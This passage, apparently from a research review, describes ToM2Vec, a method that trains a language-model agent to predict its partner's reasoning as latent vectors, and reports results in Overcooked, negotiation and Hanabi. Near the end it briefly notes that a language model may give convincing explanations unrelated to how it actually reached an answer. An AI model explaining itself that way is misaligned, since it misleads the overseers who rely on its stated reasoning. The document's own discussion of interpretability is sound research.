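1. The partner looks at its own view of the game and writes out its reasoning about what to do.
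2. The program takes ten hidden states from this reasoning: one from the start, one from the end, and one from the middle of each of eight stretches in between.
3. The agent, which sees only its own view, produces ten vectors of its own. It feeds each one back in as input for the next, without turning any of them into words.
4. Training adjusts the agent so that its ten vectors point in the same directions as the partner's.

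With ẑₖ for the agent's k-th vector and zₖ for the partner's, training minimises

1 − (1/10) × Σₖ cos(ẑₖ, zₖ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent gets no reward for playing well. During a real game it has no access to its partner's reasoning, so it produces the ten vectors from what it can see. It then writes its own reasoning and acts, with the vectors as part of its input.

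The researchers compared this agent with others that used the same small model in three Overcooked kitchens. They also paused games to ask each agent which job its partner was doing and what action it would take next. Each question had six options.

| Agent | Partner's job named correctly | Next action predicted correctly | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.0% | 55.3% | 94.7 |
| Prompted to consider its partner | 55.0% | 56.3% | 96.4 |
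| Trained to write a summary of its partner's reasoning | 59.3% | 61.3% | 97.6 |
| Majority choice of three attempts | 54.7% | 57.7% | 98.7 |
| Estimating its partner's theory-of-mind order | 60.3% | 60.0% | 98.9 |
| ToM2Vec | 62.3% | 64.0% | 106.7 |
| Shown its partner's intent and next action | – | – | 117.7 |

ToM2Vec's lead was statistically significant in 16 of 18 comparisons across the three kitchens. Results in other games were less certain. In a six-party negotiation, the share of games that ended in a deal rose from 62% to 71%, but with only 100 games per method, the difference from each alternative could be due to chance. In Hanabi, the score rose from 8.9 to 11.3 out of 25, a significant improvement over the untrained model but not over the model trained to write summaries.

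### What knowing the partner's intent is worth

An agent given its partner's intent and next action scored 21.3 points, or about one soup per game, more than an agent only prompted to consider its partner. Qwen3-8B can therefore use accurate information about its partner. The prompt added only 1.7 points to the untrained score and hardly improved the agent's predictions, so the main obstacle for this model was predicting what the partner would do, and prompting did not give it that ability.

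The figure of 117.7 is a generous upper limit because it depends on knowing the partner's next action, which is partly random and can't always be inferred. ToM2Vec gained 12 of the 23 points between the untrained agent and this limit, and some of the remaining 11 may be impossible to gain.

Better predictions do not fully explain ToM2Vec's lead. The agent trained to write summaries scored 9 points less, even though it predicted its partner's next action almost as well. With 300 questions per category, that small difference in prediction could be chance. In a separate test, an observer had to say where a cook would look for ingredients that someone had moved while the cook was away. ToM2Vec and a majority vote over three attempts both got 88% right, but they scored 106.7 and 98.7 in the kitchens. Agents that answer equally well can still act differently, which is a much milder form of the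 gap that Riemer and colleagues described.

Knowing the partner also matters less here than being good at the game. In Cramped Room, the agent that was told everything about its partner scored 110. Policies trained by ordinary self-play scored 257 there with partners from other training runs, although the two versions of the game are not identical. Sivakumaran and colleagues also paired their agent with models it had not trained with:

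| Partner | Untrained agent | ToM2Vec agent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 106 |
| Gemma 4, small version | 81 | 89 |
| GPT-5.4 | 167 | 185 |

ToM2Vec added 17.3 points when the partner was GPT-5.4, so what the agent learned from copies of a small model carried over to a much stronger partner it hadn't trained with. But replacing the Qwen partner with GPT-5.4 added about 72 points even when the agent was untrained. The agent had also practised on situations from the same game, so these results show that it can handle new partners, but not that it can handle new tasks.

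### Text or vectors

Sivakumaran and colleagues argue that text is a poor medium for a partner model because a written description tends to commit the agent to one hypothesis, while a vector can blend several. Suppose that in some situation the partner goes for onions 70% of the time and dishes 30% of the time, and the agent can't tell which it will be. The training formula then favours a vector that points along a weighted average of the two directions, closer to onions, whereas a summary that follows a single line of reasoning can describe only one of them.

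However, text can express uncertainty. An agent can write "probably onions, perhaps dishes", and Hypothetical Minds keeps several written hypotheses at once. The agent that learned to write summaries was trained on accounts that each described what one partner was thinking on one occasion, so its training did little to teach it to express doubt. A fairer test would be to train it to write several possibilities with a probability for each.

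Sivakumaran and colleagues tested whether the vectors respond to evidence, in a kitchen much like the two-station corridor. The partner started halfway between onions in the west and dishes in the east. As it moved east, the agent's vectors made reasoning about dishes more likely and reasoning about onions less likely. Moving west had the opposite effect. An agent that infers its partner's goal should behave this way, but the result does not show that the vectors represent two distinct hypotheses at once.

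An agent that uses vectors is harder to inspect than one with a goal model, because its vectors aren't labeled. Researchers can question the agent or measure how well its vectors predict a particular line of reasoning, but they have to know what to look for, as Mon-Williams and colleagues did with their networks.

Written reasoning is easier to read but can mislead. Riemer and colleagues note that a language model may give a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Hypothetical Minds is more transparent than a model that explains itself afterwards, because the agent writes its hypothesis before planning and then tests the hypothesis against events. Even so, before relying on the hypothesis to explain the plan, someone would have to change it and see whether the plan changed too.

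### Small models and frontier models

The evidence for training comes from a model with 8 billion parameters, and the clearest failures to act on predictions come from models released in 2023. GPT-5.4 took part in the ToM2Vec experiments only as a partner. Aharon and colleagues mostly analyzed open-weight models, the largest with 120 billion parameters. None of these results shows that a frontier model of late 2026 has the same weaknesses.

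Results with stronger models suggest that they can already coordinate, at least when they can talk or prepare. GPT-5 needed no scaffold to solve mazes with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra coordinated well in OvercookedV2, and that some of the coding agents' programs contained explicit partner models. So a frontier model may not need a designer to supply a partner model, but may still build one itself.

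Those coding agents could write and test drafts before meeting anyone, whereas an agent in a live encounter must work out what its partner is like while acting. Repeating the ToM2Vec comparison with a frontier model as the agent would show how much it still misses about its partner in a live encounter. If telling the agent its partner's intent raised its score by only a point or two, a better partner model would help little. A gain of 20 points would mean the agent still had much to learn about its partner, even if it answered questions about minds well.
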